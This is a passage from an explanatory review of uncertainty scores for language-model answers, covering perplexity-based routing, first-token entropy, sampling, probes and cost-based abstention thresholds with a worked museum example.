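| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |
| Mean | 0.681 | 0.667 | 0.782 | 0.546 |

On MMLU-Pro the two methods were close, and only the difference for Qwen was statistically significant. On TriviaQA the router's performance fell almost to chance. Nguyen's explanation is that the router had learned which kinds of MMLU-Pro question are hard, whereas log-probability depends on the answer the model has just written. This router did not transfer to a new set of questions, but one trained on trivia questions might have done much better, and Nguyen's was a simplified version of a published design.

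Log-probability did better on TriviaQA than on MMLU-Pro. TriviaQA comes closer to meeting the four conditions, but its answers were also graded differently. They counted as correct if they contained the reference answer. On MMLU-Pro, a program looked for the option letter and passed the reply to a judging model when it found none, which happened for 74% to 97% of replies. Two judging models disagreed on 13 of 100 sampled replies.

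Nguyen also reports how accurate the combined system would be on MMLU-Pro if it sent the least confident questions to the larger model. The paper has no comparison with sending questions at random, but its figures are enough to work one out. On average, the small models answered 35.8% of the questions correctly and the larger model 78.7%. If the system sends a random share $s$ of the questions, its expected accuracy in percent is

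$$35.8\,(1-s) + 78.7\,s = 35.8 + 42.9\,s$$

This assumes that both accuracies are for the same set of questions, and that each model does as well on a random part of the set as on the whole.

| Share sent | Least confident first | At random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% | 0.9 points |
| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 2.8 points |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% | 3.6 points |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% | 4.0 points |

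Most of the rise in accuracy from 35.8% to 45.3% therefore comes from using a better model on a fifth of the questions, regardless of which fifth. Sending that model a random 22% of the questions would do as well as sending it the least confident 20%. The score is more useful when most of the questions are sent. Sending 80% chosen by log-probability gives the same accuracy as sending 89% chosen at random.

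The benefit is small partly because sending a question to the larger model helps only if the small model gets it wrong and the larger one gets it right, whereas AUROC measures only how well the score predicts the small model's errors. For the least confident fifth of questions, switching models raised accuracy by 47.5 points, less than the 52.5 points for the next fifth, perhaps because some of the least confident questions were too hard for both models. For the most confident fifth, switching raised accuracy by only 23 points. Log-probability was therefore more useful for choosing which questions to keep on the small model than for choosing which to send to the larger one.

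The small model must also finish its answer before the system can compute the score. The answer took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds on average, and that time is wasted whenever the question then goes to the larger model. The router took less than a millisecond. Nguyen expects larger savings on TriviaQA, where the small models were right 55% to 72% of the time, but reports no routing results for it.

### Other scores from a single answer

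Perplexity is only one way to summarise the token probabilities of an answer, and the alternatives also need just one answer. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows* (2026), a workshop paper, use only the first token of the actual answer, after skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute the entropy $H$. The confidence is

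$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The confidence score lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability. When a model splits its probability evenly between two names, the entropy is 0.69 and the confidence score is still 0.85.

Gabriel and Wang tested this first-token score on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, a set of questions about entities, many of them obscure. The mean AUROC was 0.820. A method that samples ten more answers and measures how many agree in meaning with the original reached 0.793 and required about eleven times as much generation. The first-token score was significantly better in three of the six combinations of model and question set, and the differences in the other three could be due to chance. Its mean AUROC was higher on PopQA (0.875) than on TriviaQA (0.764), as one would expect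 if models mostly guess when asked about obscure entities.

Gabriel and Wang did not test perplexity, so any gain of their first-token score over it is unknown. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the score had an AUROC of 0.794, near the bottom of the range that other studies found for perplexity when a model judged whether answers were correct (0.79 to 0.91). The score also leaves out everything after the first token, so it can miss a model's uncertainty between George Eliot and George Sand, since both answers start with "George". Gabriel and Wang warn that the score will not reliably find false answers to which the model gives high probability. They recommend combining it with a search for evidence or human review when such errors would be dangerous.

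Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean token entropy of an answer, $\bar h$, with its highest token entropy, $h_{\max}$. The maximum keeps a single doubtful name visible in a long sentence, where the mean would hide it. To put both numbers on the same scale, they collect the token entropies from a reference set of answers and define $F(z)$ as the share of those entropies that are no higher than $z$. The score is

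$$\sqrt{F(\bar h)\,F(h_{\max})}$$

An answer gets a score of 0.72 if its mean is at least as high as 64% of the reference values and its maximum is at least as high as 81% of them. Higher scores mean more doubt. The reference set can consist of correct answers or of all available answers. Using all available answers worked just as well and requires no labels.

Across ten models and eight question sets, the median AUROC was 0.653 for the combined score, 0.652 for perplexity and 0.562 for answer length alone. The combined score beat every other single-answer score in 43 of the 80 combinations, but usually by a small margin. The comparison with perplexity is also doubtful, because the paper's tables give perplexity and mean token entropy the same AUROC, to three decimal places, in all 80 combinations. Two different scores are very unlikely to match that closely, so the researchers may have computed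 one of them twice.

Villani and colleagues present the shape of the entropy distribution as a separate sign of error. After subtracting the means, they still found a significant difference between the token entropies of correct and wrong answers in every combination. But with thousands of tokens in each test, even a tiny difference is significant, and this one barely improved the AUROC. The method is also weak on answers of fewer than ten tokens, so it helps least with the short answers on which perplexity works best.

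For those answers, plain sequence probability may be a better score. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared scores on three question sets with five models. The sequence probability of the most likely answer had a mean AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.646 for average log-probability and 0.618 for semantic entropy. The paper used word overlap to label answers as correct, which favours sequence probability, but Cao and colleagues found the same order on Natural Questions when a model judged correctness. Sequence probability and average log-probability come from the same token probabilities, so a user can compute both and keep the better one.

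### When to pay for more

If the cheap scores fail the checks, the right alternative depends on why the model is making errors.

| Method | Errors it can find | Errors it tends to miss | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Guesses that change from one run to the next | Wrong answers that the model repeats | Five to ten more answers, and often a second model to compare their meanings |
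| Asking the model whether its answer is true | Errors that the model can recognise once it reads the answer | Misconceptions that the model has learned | One more short run of the model |
| Trained probe | Errors with a detectable pattern in the model's internal activity | Errors on questions unlike the training questions | Little computation, but labeled answers and access to the internal activity |
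| Looking the answer up | Persistent errors and outdated facts | Errors in the source, and facts that no source covers | A search, and a person or model to compare the answer with the source |

Repeated sampling makes the most sense when a model words the same answer in many ways, but it is not always worth the extra computation. In tests by Villani and colleagues, three variants of a method that compares the meanings of ten sampled answers had median AUROCs of 0.647 to 0.651, no higher than perplexity's.

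Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, drew 15 extra answers to each question from two older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. On a version of Natural Questions, Gemini's accuracy rose from 28% to 63% when they kept only answers with an agreement score above 0.6. That gain is hard to judge without knowing how many answers remained. The best method also varied by type of question, as the lowest token probability in an answer was among the best scores on Natural Questions but one of the worst on grade-school maths problems. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore suggest choosing a method based on whether token probabilities are available, how long users can wait, and whether there are labeled answers to tune it on.

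Asking a model whether its answer is true gives a score, the probability of "True" or "Yes", that does not depend on how likely the answer's wording was. This method seems to need a capable model. In tests by Villani and colleagues, it was the best method on six of the eight question sets for GPT-4o-mini, with an AUROC of 0.737 on TriviaQA compared with 0.622 for perplexity. But for Llama-3-8B, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.454, slightly worse than guessing, while perplexity reached 0.727.

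Training can improve a model's judgment of its own answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) first used Qwen3-14B's untrained judgment to decide which of its TriviaQA answers to show. This filter showed answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. They then trained a copy of the model to judge answers, using 8,000 labeled answers to 2,000 questions. The trained copy showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong.

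In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct medical statements from wrong ones. Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the probes had an AUROC 0.06 to 0.11 higher than agreement among sampled answers and 0.13 to 0.31 higher than token entropy. The comparison with token entropy is weak evidence of how well entropy sorts a model's own answers, because another model wrote the statements.

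On the two larger models, asking the model whether the statement was correct did about as well as the probe and needed no training. The probes also lost 0.12 AUROC on one new set of medical exam questions and 0.21 on another. Their raw scores were poorly calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.34. A probe is therefore a reasonable choice when the questions stay similar and someone can keep labeling new answers.

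None of these three methods can reliably find a misconception that the model repeats and rates as true. Finding one takes reliable evidence from outside the model. Looking up every answer would make a confidence score unnecessary. A common compromise is to look up only the doubtful answers, but this leaves the persistent errors unchecked. If the labeled sample contained many of these errors, confident answers need checking too, at least where a mistake would be serious.

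### Choosing a threshold

A confidence threshold should depend on the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of not answering. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a correct answer a value of 1, a wrong answer a value of $-L$, and an unnecessary refusal a value of $-C$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, showing it has an expected value of $p - (1-p)L$. The model should answer when this is at least $-C$, which means

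$$p \ge \frac{L - C}{1 + L}$$

Suppose a wrong answer from a museum's question service does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, so $L$ is 9. If the service does not answer, a staff member has to, which costs as much as a correct answer is worth, so $C$ is 1. The service should show an answer if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. If staff time were free, the threshold would be 90%.

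To apply this threshold, the museum needs labeled answers to measure how often answers with a given perplexity are right. In this invented example, staff label 500 answers and sort them by perplexity into five groups of 100. The last column gives the total value over all 500 questions if the service answers the questions in that group and in every group with lower perplexity, and staff answer the rest.

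| Group | Correct | Wrong | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest perplexity) | 95 | 5 | −350 |
| 2 | 88 | 12 | −270 |
| 3 | 74 | 26 | −330 |
| 4 | 55 | 45 | −580 |
| 5 (highest perplexity) | 38 | 62 | −1,000 |

The best choice is to answer the first two groups, with the perplexity cutoff set between groups 2 and 3. Leaving all 500 questions to staff would have a value of −500. Answering group 3 as well would lower the total because only 74% of its answers are correct, which is below the 80% threshold, even though the first three groups together are 86% correct.

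With 100 answers per group, the boundary is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy is about 80% to 93% in group 2 and 65% to 82% in group 3. Fitting a smooth curve to all 500 answers uses the data better than separate groups do. Terven and colleagues did this with 500 labeled answers for the model's judgment of its own answers, and the same formula works for average log-probability $z$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha z + \beta)}}$$

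The program chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit the labels, and the service shows an answer if $\hat p$ is above the threshold.

Some users would rather set a limit on the error rate among the answers they show. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that computes an upper confidence bound on that error rate and picks the most permissive threshold that keeps the bound within the limit. If the museum allows 15% errors, the method would reject the first three groups combined. They have 43 wrong answers out of 300, or 14.3%, but the upper 95% bound is about 18%. The first two groups combined would pass, with an observed rate of 8.5% and an upper bound of about 12%.

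A threshold can fail when the kind of question changes. Terven and colleagues fitted their curve on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to Natural Questions, where even the trained copy of the model scored worse than a system that never answers. A user who moves to a new kind of question should therefore label a new sample.

The penalties can also differ from question to question. Lei and colleagues had language models compare 15,000 questions by how harmful a wrong answer would be, and gave each question its own penalty. If the penalty for not answering is 1, an answer to a quiz question with an $L$ of 2 needs only a 33% chance of being right, while an answer about a drug dose with an $L$ of 99 needs 98%. In the museum's data, even the most confident group of answers was only 95% correct, so a score in that group could not justify showing the dose without looking it up.
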